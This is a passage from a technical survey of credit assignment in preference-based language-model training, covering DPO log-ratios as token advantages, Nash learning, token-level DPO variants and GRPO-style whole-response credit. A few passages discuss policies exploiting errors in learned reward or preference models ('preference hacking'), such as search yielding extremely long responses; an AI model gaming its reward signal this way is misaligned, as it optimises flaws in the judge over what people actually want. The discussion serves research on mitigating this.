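The last model had learned to beat the initial policy. PaLM 2 preferred its summaries to the initial policy's 94.3% of the time, but the model did not do well against any other opponent. The 59.8% is weaker evidence for Nash learning over RLHF, because the RLHF model learned from a separate reward model. Munos and colleagues say that the experiment was not meant to show which approach is superior.

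A comparison by Ye and colleagues bears more directly on whether judging responses in pairs helps. They trained a Bradley–Terry reward model and a preference model from the same starting model on the same data. On reasoning questions, the preference model picked the better response 80.7% of the time and the reward model 74.2% when both started from Gemma-2B. With LLaMA3-8B, the figures were 94.8% and 87.8%. On chat and safety questions, the two kinds of model were within two percentage points. This shows that reading both responses can help a judge, but it is not evidence that the judge's preferences are intransitive, because a model may find it easier to spot an error in one solution when another is next to it.

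Ye and colleagues also study a game with a preference model and a penalty, and they mention using the log-odds, log(P / (1 − P)), as the payoff instead. If the Bradley–Terry model holds, the log-odds equal the difference between the two responses' scores, so the game separates into two independent problems in which each player maximises a reward. Token advantages can then ignore the other response again. But using log-odds doesn't remove circular preferences. In the example with three people, each preference in the circle has log-odds of log 2, or about 0.69, so the log-odds around the circle sum to 2.08, whereas score differences would sum to zero.

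### Preferences over several turns

The value of a response in a conversation may only become clear later. *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (Shani, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a chatbot that asks for more details instead of answering at once. A direct answer is usually better. If the chatbot lacks information it needs, asking may be better, but an annotator can hardly tell without seeing how the user replies and how the chatbot uses the reply. Shani and colleagues therefore have the judge compare complete conversations.

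The paper defines values for this setting that depend on two policies. The first policy continues from the current point in the conversation, while the opponent starts again from the beginning. The paper acknowledges that this looks peculiar. The opponent starts again because the finished conversation has to be compared with every conversation the opponent might have, including those that never pass through the current point.

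Without the penalty for diverging from the reference model, this value equals U(s, x), the expected payoff when the observer has read part of the first response and none of the second. Shani and colleagues note that their results also apply token by token within a single response. The advantages computed from their values are then the A terms for an observer who reads y first. Their sum along y is the average win probability of y against the opponent's policy, minus the value of the game. The result of a particular comparison also includes the B terms. A real conversation also requires luck terms for the user's turns, which neither policy controls.

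Shani and colleagues prove a counterpart of Kakade and Langford's performance difference lemma for these values. The lemma expresses the gain from changing policy against any fixed opponent in terms of differences in action-value at each step. An algorithm can therefore improve the overall win probability by improving individual choices, even though no response has a score. In their experiments, one language model taught a topic to another, and a judge compared the lessons. Training directly on preferences between whole lessons worked better than first fitting a reward model to those preferences. In a second task, a car dealer tried to sell at a high price, so the reward was known. Training on preferences did about as well there as training on the reward.

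*Multi-Step Preference Optimization via Two-Player Markov Games* also treats a conversation as a constant-sum game, but each player tries to win across all the steps. The payoff is spread over the turns from the start, which leaves less credit to divide at the end.

### Whether to maximise the win probability

The reason for using win probability as the training objective is that comparisons measure it. *Preference learning made easy* (2025) argues that methods that directly optimise win rate satisfy two formal conditions, win rate-correspondence and consistency, and that other methods don't. It recommends research into better ways to optimise win rate or better substitutes for it. It also stresses that performance depends heavily on how well the optimisation succeeds, so a sound objective doesn't guarantee a better model.

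The choice between maximizing the average score and maximizing the win probability matters even if the Bradley–Terry model is exactly right. Munos and colleagues show this with three responses whose scores are 0, log 9 and log 2. An unconstrained policy should always give the second response under either objective. But suppose the policy has to give the first response twice as often as the second, as a strong penalty for leaving the reference model might require. Giving the first two responses with probabilities 2/3 and 1/3 yields an average score of 0.73. Always giving the third yields only 0.69, yet it beats the mixture with probability 50/99, just over one half. The second response's high score raises the mixture's average, but the mixture gives that response only a third of the time, and winning by a larger margin doesn't count as more than one win.

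The win probability ignores how much better one response is than another, which can be a drawback. A policy that is slightly better than its rival on six prompts out of ten and dangerously wrong on the other four has a win probability of 0.6 if the judge always notices the difference. An objective sensitive to the size of the errors would rank the rival higher. Bradley–Terry scores are only a partial remedy because they come from the same choices. A large gap between two scores means that annotators agree about which response is better, and they may agree as much about a trivial fault as about a dangerous one.

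Another objection is that the preference model, like a reward model, makes mistakes that a policy can exploit, most of all on responses unlike those in the data. Ye and colleagues found an average KL divergence of 456 between Gemma-7B and Gemma-2B, even though the two models belong to the same family. They conclude that a fixed dataset is unlikely to cover the responses of the best policy, so they collect new comparisons during training. *Mitigating Preference Hacking in Policy Optimization with Pessimism* (2025) instead changes the game so that the policy has to be preferable only to competitors that stay within the responses the data could contain. During training, an opposing player adjusts the preference model against the policy. The objection applies to any learned judge, so it isn't a reason to prefer scores to win probabilities.

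## Log-ratios of a preference-trained model as token advantages

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues introduced direct preference optimisation (DPO) in 2023. It trains the language model directly on pairs of responses, so it needs neither a reward model nor a preference model. Rafailov and colleagues later argued that the trained model contains token advantages. If they are right, anyone with the trained model and the reference model can calculate a token's credit by comparing the probabilities the two models give it, without estimating the value of any prefix.

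### Direct preference optimisation

DPO starts from the usual RLHF problem of maximising the expected reward minus the KL penalty. This problem has an exact solution. The best policy multiplies the reference model's probability for each response by an exponential of the reward:

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the average of exp(r / β) over the reference model's responses, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. Nobody can compute it for a real model, because it involves every possible response. But solving the equation for the reward gives

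r(x, y) = β log(π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + β log Z(x)

and two responses to the same prompt share the same Z(x), so it cancels from their score difference. The Bradley–Terry win probability then depends only on the log-ratios of the two responses. DPO puts the model in training, π, in the place of the unknown π* and minimises

−log σ(β log(π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)) − β log(π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)))

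over the collected comparisons, where y_w is the chosen response and y_l the rejected one. This is the loss for fitting a reward model, with β times the log-ratio of the response in place of the score. Researchers call that quantity the model's implicit reward.

At each update, DPO raises the log-probability of every token in the chosen response and lowers that of every token in the rejected one, all with the same weight. This weight is the probability that the model currently gives to the rejected response being the better one. Any differences between the tokens' log-ratios arise because the updates from many pairs combine in one network.

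### Soft values

The token-level result needs a new kind of value. Define the soft value of a prefix by

V*(s) = β log Σₐ π_ref(a | s) exp(V*(sa) / β)

and let the soft value of a finished response be its reward. V*(s) is the best return that any policy can achieve from s after paying the penalties for the tokens still to come. At the prompt it equals β log Z(x).

The optimal policy chooses each token with probability

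π*(a | s) = π_ref(a | s) exp((V*(sa) − V*(s)) / β)

Taking logarithms gives the result of Rafailov and colleagues:

β log(π*(yₜ | sₜ) / π_ref(yₜ | sₜ)) = V*(sₜ₊₁) − V*(sₜ)

The right-hand side is the soft advantage, meaning an advantage computed from soft values. It includes the penalties for later tokens but not the penalty for the token itself. If it included that penalty too, every token's advantage would be exactly zero, because at the optimum all tokens have the same value once their own penalties are subtracted.

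The soft advantages telescope just as the ordinary ones do, so along any response

β log(π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) = r(x, y) − V*(x)

In reward-shaping terms, the log-ratios are the original reward reshaped with V* as the potential. Such reshaping preserves the optimal policies, and Rafailov and colleagues add that it also preserves every preference between two complete responses to the same prompt. DPO can therefore represent any reward, including one already assigned token by token, without losing any information that such comparisons could provide.

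### The two-token example with soft values

Take the earlier two-token example, with its policy as the reference model and β = 1. Working backwards,

V*(a) = log(0.5 × e¹ + 0.5 × e^0.2) = 0.678

V*(b) = log(0.25 × e^0.8 + 0.75 × e⁰) = 0.267

V*(x) = log(0.6 × e^0.678 + 0.4 × e^0.267) = 0.533

| Response | Soft advantages | V*(x) plus their sum | Ordinary advantages | V(x) plus their sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
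| ac | +0.145, +0.322 | 1.0 | +0.16, +0.40 | 1.0 |
| ad | +0.145, −0.478 | 0.2 | +0.16, −0.40 | 0.2 |
| bc | −0.266, +0.533 | 0.8 | −0.24, +0.60 | 0.8 |
| bd | −0.266, −0.267 | 0.0 | −0.24, −0.20 | 0.0 |

The soft advantages are also the log-ratios of the optimal model to the reference model. The optimal model writes c after a with probability 0.690 and the reference model does so with probability 0.5, so the log-ratio is log(0.690 / 0.5) = 0.322.

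Both splits are exact, but they use different baselines. The ordinary advantage of c is how much c raises the expected reward above what the reference model would have got from that point. The soft advantage instead compares c with what the optimised model would have got, net of penalties. The optimised model usually writes c after a, so the soft advantage gives c less credit and d more blame.

At the prompt, the log-ratios average about −0.02 under the reference model and about +0.02 under the optimised one, so they are not centred. Instead, the average of exp(log-ratio) under the reference model is 1 at any prefix, and here 0.6 × e^0.145 + 0.4 × e^−0.266 = 1. This condition holds because the trained model's probabilities add up to 1, and it takes the place of centring in the uniqueness proof. If we exponentiate before averaging, we can show that only one set of token terms satisfies the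 condition and adds up to the reward minus a constant.

The average log-ratio under the reference model is minus the KL divergence from the reference model to the trained one, so it is negative whenever the two models differ. Rafailov and colleagues use this to explain why chosen responses often become less probable during DPO training, which had puzzled people who use the method. Developers often make the reference model by fine-tuning on the chosen responses, and in that case the log-ratios of those responses fall on average. A response can therefore have a negative total log-ratio without being bad.

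The split also depends on β:

| β | V*(x) | a | c after a | d after a |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −0.80 |
| 0.1 | 0.884 | +0.047 | +0.069 | −0.731 |
| 1 | 0.533 | +0.145 | +0.322 | −0.478 |
| 10 | 0.449 | +0.159 | +0.392 | −0.408 |
| Very large | 0.44 | +0.16 | +0.40 | −0.40 |

As β grows, the optimal policy moves closer to the reference model and the log-ratios shrink toward zero, but their product with β approaches the ordinary advantages of the reference model. As β shrinks, V* approaches the highest reward still reachable, so the best tokens get an advantage of zero and every other token gets a negative advantage.

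### An identity that holds for every model

The main objection to this view is that the sum is not evidence for it. The token log-ratios add up to the log-ratio of the response by the chain rule, however well or badly the model was trained.

Suppose the data in the example compare only ac with bd, whose true scores differ by 1. One model that fits these data perfectly leaves all the second-token probabilities unchanged and writes a with probability 0.803. Its log-ratios are +0.291 for a, −0.709 for b, and zero for every second token. The first two differ by 1, so the model predicts the right win probability, 0.73, and its terms add up to its implicit reward. But c gets no credit, although it accounts for most of the credit in ac under either exact split.

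A good reply is that the log-ratios of any model are exactly the soft advantages for that model's own implicit reward. Rafailov and colleagues make this point when they say that a language model is always optimal for some reward. Dividing the implicit reward among the tokens therefore introduces no error. If a token's term is wrong, the model must also have the wrong reward for some complete response. The model above gives ad and ac the same implicit reward, although ac should win 69% of comparisons between them. Adding that comparison to the data would expose the mistake.

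The problem disappears with enough comparisons. Four responses have three independent score differences, and the example model has three free probabilities (those of a, of c after a, and of c after b). If the judge follows the Bradley–Terry formula and the data cover all the differences, DPO has a single solution and its log-ratios are the correct soft advantages.

A real dataset often has only two responses for a prompt, out of a vast number of possible ones. The claim that log-ratios are token advantages therefore depends on the model having learned, from comparisons on other prompts, the right reward for responses that no annotator saw. I think debate about the claim should focus on whether the model generalises this way, because the algebra is sound but cannot show that it does.

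### Tests of implicit token rewards

Rafailov and colleagues trained Pythia 2.8B, a small language model, to summarise Reddit posts. For a post about a job offer of 38,000 dollars, they took a correct summary, changed the salary to 250,000 and the job to a management position, and computed each token's log-ratio. The two errors stood out, and the other tokens kept roughly the values they had before. Token advantages should behave this way, but the evidence comes from a handful of hand-picked texts, and Rafailov and colleagues describe it as qualitative.

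If the log-ratios are soft advantages, searching for the most probable text under the trained model is the same as searching for the text with the best penalised reward. They also tested this on 256 test prompts, with GPT-4 as the judge. A search that kept five candidate continuations at a time won 10–15% more often than ordinary generation. With more candidates, the responses became extremely long and the win rate fell. A more thorough search over the true reward should not give worse results, so the implicit reward had errors that the search found.

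Papers disagree about how accurate implicit rewards are for whole responses. *DPO Meets PPO* (Zhong, Shan and colleagues, 2024) reports that DPO models often rank responses about as well as reward models do, while *AlignDistil* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that DPO rewards generally perform worse. We can't infer much about tokens from either finding, because a model may rank the responses in a test correctly and still credit the wrong tokens.

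Training another model on the log-ratios is a more informative test. In Reinforced Token Optimization (RTO), Zhong and colleagues first train a model with DPO. They then train a second policy with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard policy-gradient algorithm, using the DPO model's log-ratio as a reward at every token. The policy also receives the usual penalty at each token and a score from a small reward model at the end. All the models started from Llama-3-8B, and the preference data came from UltraFeedback, a public collection.

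The useful part of the experiment is a set of variants that place the reward on different tokens. The figures are win rates, corrected for length or style, on two benchmarks where a language model judges the answers.

| Training reward | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Log-ratio at each token (RTO) | 27.00 | 20.3 |
| Log-ratios added up and paid at the end of each sentence | 23.77 | 19.0 |
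| Log-ratios added up and paid at the end of the response | 21.09 | 13.1 |
| Log-ratio at each token, with the total corrected to the reward model's score | 27.52 | 19.2 |
| Ordinary PPO with a larger reward model | 19.47 | 16.2 |

The first three rows distribute the same log-ratios differently, and the policy does better the earlier the log-ratios arrive. In the fourth row, the log-ratios cancel out of the total and serve only as reward shaping, yet the policy does about as well as with RTO. So nearly all the benefit comes from the timing of the log-ratios rather than from what they add to the total. RTO also matched ordinary PPO with about an eighth of the data.

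This is good evidence that DPO's log-ratios carry useful information about tokens, but weaker evidence that they are the right advantages, because a potential can speed up learning without being the true value. None of these variants spreads the same total reward evenly over the tokens, so the comparison does not show how much of the benefit comes from putting the reward on the right tokens and how much comes from giving it early.

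Zhong and colleagues also prove that token rewards can greatly reduce the number of trials needed to find the best response. In their example with two possible tokens and responses of length three, a learner needs up to eight trials with whole-response rewards and at most four with token rewards. But the token rewards in the proof are the log-probabilities of an already excellent model, so the learner can tell immediately when a prefix can no longer lead to the best response. The theorem shows the benefit of already having such rewards, whereas DPO has to infer them from comparisons of whole responses.

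*AlignDistil* dispenses with sampled token rewards. It gives the new model a teacher, which is a complete probability distribution over the next token at every prefix. The teacher mixes the logits of the DPO model and the reference model (logits are the raw scores that a model turns into probabilities):

z_teacher = (β₀ / β) z_DPO + (1 − β₀ / β) z_ref

Here β₀ is the penalty strength in DPO and β is the penalty strength in the new training. If β is half of β₀, the teacher moves twice as far from the reference model as DPO did. Zhang and colleagues state that imitating this teacher is equivalent to RLHF with the DPO reward. This is exact when β = β₀, but in general it omits a normalising term that varies with the prefix. With β₀ = 1 and β = 0.5 in the two-token example, the teacher writes a with probability 0.773, while the optimal probability is 0.770. They differ because the teacher's adjustment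 to each token doesn't account for its adjustments to later tokens.

DPO rewards are inaccurate, so Zhang and colleagues replace the reference model in the reward with a model trained by DPO in the reverse direction, which they find generalises better. They also vary the step size from token to token. They report better results than existing methods on three benchmarks and faster convergence than variants of their method that use a single number per token or per response.

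*TGDPO* (2025) uses the log-ratios from a first round of DPO as token rewards in a second round of preference training. The second round's loss uses each token's reward to set how far the policy may depart from the reference model at that token. Even in a rejected response, a token counts as bad only if its reward is negative. Any error in the first model's token rewards carries over into the second model.

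### The regret model of preference

The Bradley–Terry formula assumes that people compare the rewards that two responses earned. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell et al., 2023) instead assumes that people compare how good the decisions were. In one of its examples, an agent on a grid receives a reward of −1 for each step until it reaches a goal. Two short segments of behaviour each have a total reward of −2, but one follows a shortest path toward the goal, while the other leaves the agent two steps further away than when it started. Most people would prefer the first.

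Regret captures the difference. The regret of a segment is the best return available at its start, minus what the segment earned and the best return still available at its end. For the two segments it is 0 and 4. It is also the sum of the optimal advantages with the sign reversed, where an optimal advantage measures an action against the best possible policy. The regret model puts these sums into the logistic function:

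P(first preferred) = σ(sum of optimal advantages in the first − sum in the second)

The optimal advantages are the numbers in the top row of the β table, zero for the best tokens and negative for the rest.

For language models, the two assumptions are usually equivalent. Knox and colleagues note that the regret model reduces to the reward model when transitions are deterministic and both segments start in the same state and run to the end. Two complete responses to the same prompt meet these conditions. Comparisons of complete responses therefore can't show whether annotators were judging outcomes or decisions, however many there are, but comparisons of unfinished responses could.

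Knox and colleagues' title warns against mistaking a learned advantage function for a reward. If people judge by regret, a function fitted to their choices is an advantage function, and one should use it by picking the action with the highest advantage. Many developers instead treat it as a reward and run reinforcement learning on it. Using the exact optimal advantage this way is wasteful but harmless, because it preserves the optimal policies and acts as a very well-shaped reward. In their experiments, an agent learned faster from the fitted advantage than from the true reward.

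Using an approximate advantage function as a reward is dangerous because of its errors. The best action in each state should have an advantage of exactly zero, but an approximation will be slightly off. An agent that treats the function as a reward will then circle forever if some loop of states has a positive total, and will hurry to finish if every loop has a negative total. Knox and colleagues compared using the function as a reward with using it as an advantage in 1,080 runs on small grid worlds. The results differed in 75 runs, and in 73 of these the sign of the highest loop total correctly predicted which use did better.

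Knox and colleagues treat a whole response as one action and make no claim about individual tokens. A growing text can't loop back to an earlier prefix, but its length can vary, and per-token errors add up with length. An error of 0.01 per token adds 1 point to a response of 100 tokens and 5 points to one of 500. RTO uses an estimated advantage as a reward, which is the practice Knox and colleagues warn about. Zhong and colleagues say they keep the reward model's score at the end of the response partly to stop responses from becoming extremely long or short. The very long responses in Rafailov and colleagues' search may have a similar cause.

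### Preference losses defined at each prefix

DPO constrains the log-ratios of individual tokens only through their sum over the response. Several methods try to improve on this by writing the preference model in terms of tokens.

Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Token-level Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the ordinary advantages of the reference model. At each prefix, their method (TDPO) looks for the next-token distribution that maximises the expected advantage minus a KL penalty. For the best such policy,

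A_ref(s, a) = β log(π(a | s) / π_ref(a | s)) + β KL(π_ref ‖ π at s)

In the two-token example, this policy writes a with probability 0.691. The log-ratio for a is 0.141 and the KL term is 0.019, which add up to the ordinary advantage of 0.16. Adding the KL term centres the log-ratio. However, the policy chooses each token as if the reference model would write the rest, so it differs slightly from the policy that DPO aims for, which writes a with probability 0.693.

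Ordinary advantages also add up to the reward minus a constant, so Zeng and colleagues can put them into the Bradley–Terry formula. The resulting loss is DPO's with one extra term, the difference between the two responses in accumulated KL divergence. They then modify it in a second version, which blocks the gradient through the chosen response's KL term and scales the extra term by a factor of 0.5. They tested both on Anthropic's HH dataset with Pythia 2.8B:

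| Method | Accuracy (%) | Diversity (entropy) |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 59.43 | 3.196 |
| TDPO, as derived | 60.08 | 4.727 |
| TDPO, modified | 67.33 | 4.915 |

The derived loss kept the responses much more varied but hardly improved accuracy. Most of the accuracy gain came from the modifications, which do not follow from the theory of advantages. When Zhong and colleagues ran TDPO as a baseline, it beat DPO on AlpacaEval 2 with the length correction (20.13 against 17.40), but did no better without the correction or on Arena-Hard.

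Two 2026 papers criticize TDPO for still applying the Bradley–Terry formula to whole responses. *Autoregressive Direct Preference Optimization* (Oi, Ukai and colleagues, 2026) applies it to each pair of equal-length prefixes and multiplies the resulting probabilities. This moves the sum over tokens outside the log σ in the loss. Suppose the chosen response leads by 3 at the first position and trails by 1 at the second. DPO adds these to get a lead of 2, which gives a loss of 0.13. The new loss is 0.05 + 1.31 = 1.36, because a strong token can no longer make up for a weak one. The method can compare longer pieces of text instead of tokens, and with one piece per response it is the same as DPO.

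The product is an odd model of a single choice. If two responses are level at both of two positions, it gives each a 0.25 probability of beating the other. The remaining 0.5 goes to outcomes where each response wins at one position, which an annotator choosing between whole responses could not have produced. Oi and colleagues support their method with the lemma that every reward can be written as a sum of prefix rewards. The lemma is true, since the whole reward can be put on the last token, but it doesn't make every such sum suitable. They treat prefix rewards as equivalent if they differ by an amount that depends on the earlier tokens. When the whole reward is on the last token of the two-token example, this adjustment gives ac a total of 0.322 and bc a total of 0.533, although ac has the higher reward. The first token's term has to reflect what can follow, as soft values do.

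Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *TokenRatio*, criticise earlier methods for leaving it implicit whether the policy is optimal at each prefix. Their method, Token-level Bregman Preference Optimization (TBPO), assumes that at each position the chosen response's token beats the rejected one's with probability

σ(S(chosen prefix, chosen token) − S(rejected prefix, rejected token))

The score S is the reference model's action-value in one version and its advantage in the other. The two tokens follow different prefixes, so terms that depend only on the prefix no longer cancel. Nguyen and colleagues correct for this with a weight at each position. In the action-value version, a small extra network estimates this weight, which shrinks when the chosen response was already ahead, so the next token does not get credit for an earlier lead. They fit the model by matching probability ratios, a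 technique that *Preference Optimization by Estimating the Ratio of the Data Distribution* (2025) had applied to whole responses. On instruction following, dialogue and summarisation, they report better alignment, more stable training and more diverse output than DPO and earlier token-level methods.

Both of these methods use one judgement about two finished responses as a label at every position. In the two-token example, bc beats ad 65% of the time because its reward is higher by 0.6. Whenever bc wins, the methods label b as better than a at the first position, even though a is the better first token by either measure and bc wins only because of its second token. Other comparisons will often favour a, and the weights in TBPO allow for differences between the prefixes, but the annotator still never compared a with b.

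## One reward for the whole response, or shares set by weights

Many developers give every token in a response the same signal, without trying to find out what each one contributed, and models trained this way do well on mathematics and other reasoning tasks. Other developers divide the reward among the tokens using weights, which can come from the model's attention, sentence boundaries or a token's position. The undivided reward has the better mathematical guarantee, although dividing it may seem more careful.

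### The same number for every token

Ahmadian and colleagues (2024) argue in *Back to Basics* for keeping the reward undivided. They reason that a language model that has already learned to follow instructions is a strong policy, so RLHF doesn't need PPO's estimates of the value of unfinished text. They treat the whole response as one action and use REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO), in which the model writes several responses to a prompt and each response's credit is its reward minus the average reward of the others. They report better results with RLOO than with PPO or DPO.

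Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which DeepSeek researchers introduced in 2024, is similar. It subtracts the whole group's average reward, including the response's own, from each response's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. *The Cancellation Hypothesis in Critic-Free RL* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes the result as a single advantage that all the tokens in a response share. This advantage belongs to the whole response and differs from a token advantage.

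Suppose the model in the two-token example writes *ac*, *ad*, *bd* and *bd*, with rewards of 1, 0.2, 0 and 0. RLOO gives each token of *ac* a credit of +0.93, each token of *ad* −0.13, and each token of the other two responses −0.40. Subtracting the group average of 0.3 instead gives +0.70, −0.10 and −0.30, which is ¾ of the RLOO credits. GRPO then divides these by the standard deviation of the rewards, 0.41. Tokens within a response still have equal credit, but the division gives more weight to prompts whose responses have similar rewards.

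Under both methods, the token *a* in *ad* gets negative credit, although *a* is the better first token. This apparent mistake disappears on average.

### Why the expected gradient is the same

Let gₜ be the gradient of log π(yₜ | sₜ), the change in the model's parameters that makes token yₜ more likely after the prefix sₜ. gₜ averages to zero over tokens sampled from the policy at that prefix, because the token probabilities always add up to 1.

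Whole-response credit multiplies gₜ by r − V(x). With exact values this is the sum of all the token advantages, so the product is

(A₁ + … + Aₙ) × gₜ

Every term except Aₜ × gₜ, which uses the token's own advantage, averages to zero, for the same reason that advantages at different positions are uncorrelated. The factor from the earlier position is already fixed when the model chooses the later token, and the later factor, whether an advantage or gₜ, averages to zero over that choice.

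Hence

E[(r − V(x)) gₜ] = E[Aₜ gₜ]

Adding this up over t shows that whole-response credit and token advantages give the same expected policy gradient. The proof assumes the responses were sampled from the policy being trained. Any baseline that does not depend on the response can replace V(x), which is why RLOO leaves a response's own reward out of the baseline for that response.

In the example, with V(x) = 0.44, both tokens of *ad* get 0.2 − 0.44 = −0.24 and both tokens of *ac* get +0.56. The model writes *c* and *d* equally often after *a*, so the average credit of *a* is 0.5 × 0.56 − 0.5 × 0.24 = +0.16, which equals its advantage. The same calculation for *b* gives 0.25 × 0.36 − 0.75 × 0.44 = −0.24.

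The two methods differ in how noisy their gradient estimates are. For the one parameter that sets the log-odds of *a* against *b*, the gradient is +0.4 when the model writes *a* and −0.6 when it writes *b*. Multiplying by the token advantages gives an estimate of 0.064 or 0.144, depending on the token. Multiplying by the whole-response credit gives 0.224, −0.096, −0.216 or 0.264, depending on the response. Both estimates average 0.096, but their variances are 0.0015 and 0.0342, so whole-response credit needs about 22 times as many responses to estimate this gradient equally well.

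The problem grows with the length of the response. The variance of the reward is the sum of the variances of the token advantages, so the average token in a 500-token response accounts for 1/500 of it, and nearly all the signal that token receives is about other tokens. Whether token advantages are worth using depends on how easily and accurately they can be estimated, because a bad estimate can bias the gradient, while whole-response credit only makes it noisy.

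### Correcting for an older policy

Developers often break the condition that the current policy generated the responses. For instance, Cheng and colleagues make four updates with each batch of 1,024 responses, so the last three updates use responses from a slightly older policy. GRPO corrects for this by multiplying each token's credit by the ratio of its probability under the current policy to its probability under the older one.

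Zheng and colleagues (2025) object to this in *Group Sequence Policy Optimization*. Such ratios are meant to correct an average over many samples, but the data contain only one sampled token at each prefix, so the ratios add noise that accumulates over a long response. Zheng and colleagues argue that the correction should apply to the whole response because the reward does. Their method, GSPO, takes the ratio of the two policies' probabilities for the whole response, takes its nth root for a response of n tokens, and uses the result for every token. They report more stable and efficient training than with GRPO, especially for mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their network for each token.

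The match between units is less exact than the argument suggests. GSPO takes a root of the ratio for the whole response, but the correct ratio has no root. If each of 500 tokens became 2% more likely, the correct ratio would be about 20,000, while GSPO would use 1.02. Token ratios also have their own justification, because on average they give the gradient of Kakade and Langford's approximation, which applies the old policy's advantages at the prefixes that the old policy reaches. Both methods are approximations, and GSPO's reported benefit is stability. GSPO is not evidence against token credit, since Zheng and colleagues also describe a version that allows a different credit for each token.

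### Token updates that go against the response's sign

Cheng and colleagues measured every token's log-probability before and after single GRPO training steps on mathematics problems. Nearly half the tokens moved against the sign of their response's advantage, although GRPO is usually described as making the tokens of good responses more likely and those of bad responses less likely. The proportion of tokens that became more likely was very similar in good and bad responses. This pattern largely disappeared when they trained only on the good responses.

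Their explanation is that every token's update also changes the probabilities of other tokens. To a first approximation, the change for token j is

Δ log pⱼ ≈ (η / N) × [Aⱼ ‖gⱼ‖² + Σ Aₖ ⟨gⱼ, gₖ⟩]

Here η is the step size, N is the number of tokens in the batch, and the sum runs over all tokens k other than j. Each token's A is the credit given to its whole response. The inner product ⟨gⱼ, gₖ⟩ measures how much making token k more likely also makes token j more likely.

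Cheng and colleagues analyze only the model's last layer and find that this coupling is substantial mainly between two occurrences of the same token when the model was unsure of both. The coupling contains the factor (1 − p)(1 − q), where p and q are the probabilities the model gave the two occurrences. The factor is 0.56 for probabilities of 0.2 and 0.3, and 0.0025 when both are 0.95. They checked this by leaving selected tokens out of an update. Tokens that met both conditions had raised the studied token's probability in 75% of cases, compared with about 50% for random tokens.

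The two-token example shows why such reversals should be expected. If a batch contains *ac* and *ad*, the token *a* follows the same prefix in both, so its gradient is the same. Together, the credits of +0.56 and −0.24 make *a* more likely, even in *ad*, where the credit is negative. When the prefixes are identical, this is the averaging in the equal-gradient proof. Between different prefixes, the effect depends on the network treating them as similar, and the proof does not guarantee that a token deserves the same credit after each.

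Cheng and colleagues tested whether GRPO's updates raise the probability of the tokens that improve the chance of success. They had the model complete the text many times from just before and just after a sampled token. The difference between the two success rates is a direct estimate of the token's advantage. Tokens that GRPO had made more likely had higher estimated advantages on average than those it had made less likely, in both good and bad responses. The gap grew when each batch contained more prompts or more responses per prompt. It shrank, and sometimes reversed, when nearly all the responses were right or nearly all were wrong.

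The cancellation hypothesis is that tokens common to good and bad responses receive opposing pushes that cancel, leaving a net push on the tokens that distinguish the good ones. Training only on good responses mostly reinforced formatting, whereas GRPO shifted the updates towards words that carry the reasoning. If so, it should help to keep all responses to a prompt in the same update and to balance right and wrong answers. Together, these changes raised the average score on six mathematics benchmarks from 37.8% to 45.0% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, whose ordinary training had collapsed, but only from 49.1% to 50.8% for Qwen3-4B. All the experiments used mathematics with right-or-wrong rewards, so it is not clear how well the cancellation works with a preference score.

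### Sharing the reward among sentences and tokens

A token's credit gives the right expected gradient if its average, over everything the policy might write after that token, equals the token's advantage plus a number that depends only on the prefix. The extra number has no effect on the expected gradient because its product with gₜ averages to zero. Whole-response credit meets this condition, with V(sₜ) − V(x) as the extra number. The condition does not require credits to add up to the reward, and shares that do add up to it can still fail the condition.

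Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *S2T-RLHF*, share the reward first among sentences and then among the tokens of each sentence. The method works as follows:

1. Delete one word from a sentence, up to three different ways, and record how the reward model's score and the sentence's embedding (its numerical representation) change.
2. Fit a vector to these changes that describes which shifts in the sentence's meaning affect the score.
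3. Compare the vectors of all the sentences and compute their shares with a formula based on Nash bargaining, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint gain.
4. Within each sentence, have a small network assign every token a positive number, and divide by the total to get the token's share.

The shares add up to the reward. In training, though, Chen and colleagues multiply the credit for the whole response by each token's share divided by the average share. Credit therefore has the same sign for every token in a response and varies only in size.

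The following shares show what can go wrong. They are contrived, but nothing about positive shares with a fixed total rules them out.

| Response | Whole-response credit | Share of first token | Credit of first token |
|---|---|---|---|
| ac | +0.56 | 20% | +0.224 |
| ad | −0.24 | 80% | −0.384 |
| bc | +0.36 | 80% | +0.576 |
| bd | −0.44 | 20% | −0.176 |

The average share is 50%, so a share of 20% multiplies the credit by 0.4 and a share of 80% multiplies it by 1.6. In every response, the two tokens' credits still average to the whole-response credit. But the average credit of *a* is −0.08 and that of *b* is +0.012, so training makes the worse first token more likely. This happens because the share of *a* depends on whether *c* or *d* comes next, so the credits of +0.56 and −0.24 no longer enter the average in their proper proportions, and more data will not correct this.

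Even equal shares can cause problems when responses differ in length. The original GRPO formula divides each response's contribution by its number of tokens, so a token in a correct 100-token response gets five times as much credit as a token in a correct 500-token response. A token's credit therefore depends on how much the model writes after it.

Crediting each token with its own share of the reward plus all later shares solves only part of the problem. The first token correctly gets the whole reward, but each later token's credit leaves out the shares of the tokens before it. This is harmless if those shares were fixed before the model chose the token, as in reward shaping, but not if they depend on that choice.

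Chen and colleagues attribute the benefit of their shares to a kind of regularisation that spreads a noisy signal in a way that fits how people judge text. They do not claim that the shares are accurate, and they argue that very fine credit can amplify the reward model's errors. To limit the damage from wrong shares, they cap the multiplier and mix the result with ordinary whole-response credit. With an equal mixture, the average credits in the example become +0.04 for *a* and −0.114 for *b*, and training again favours the right token.

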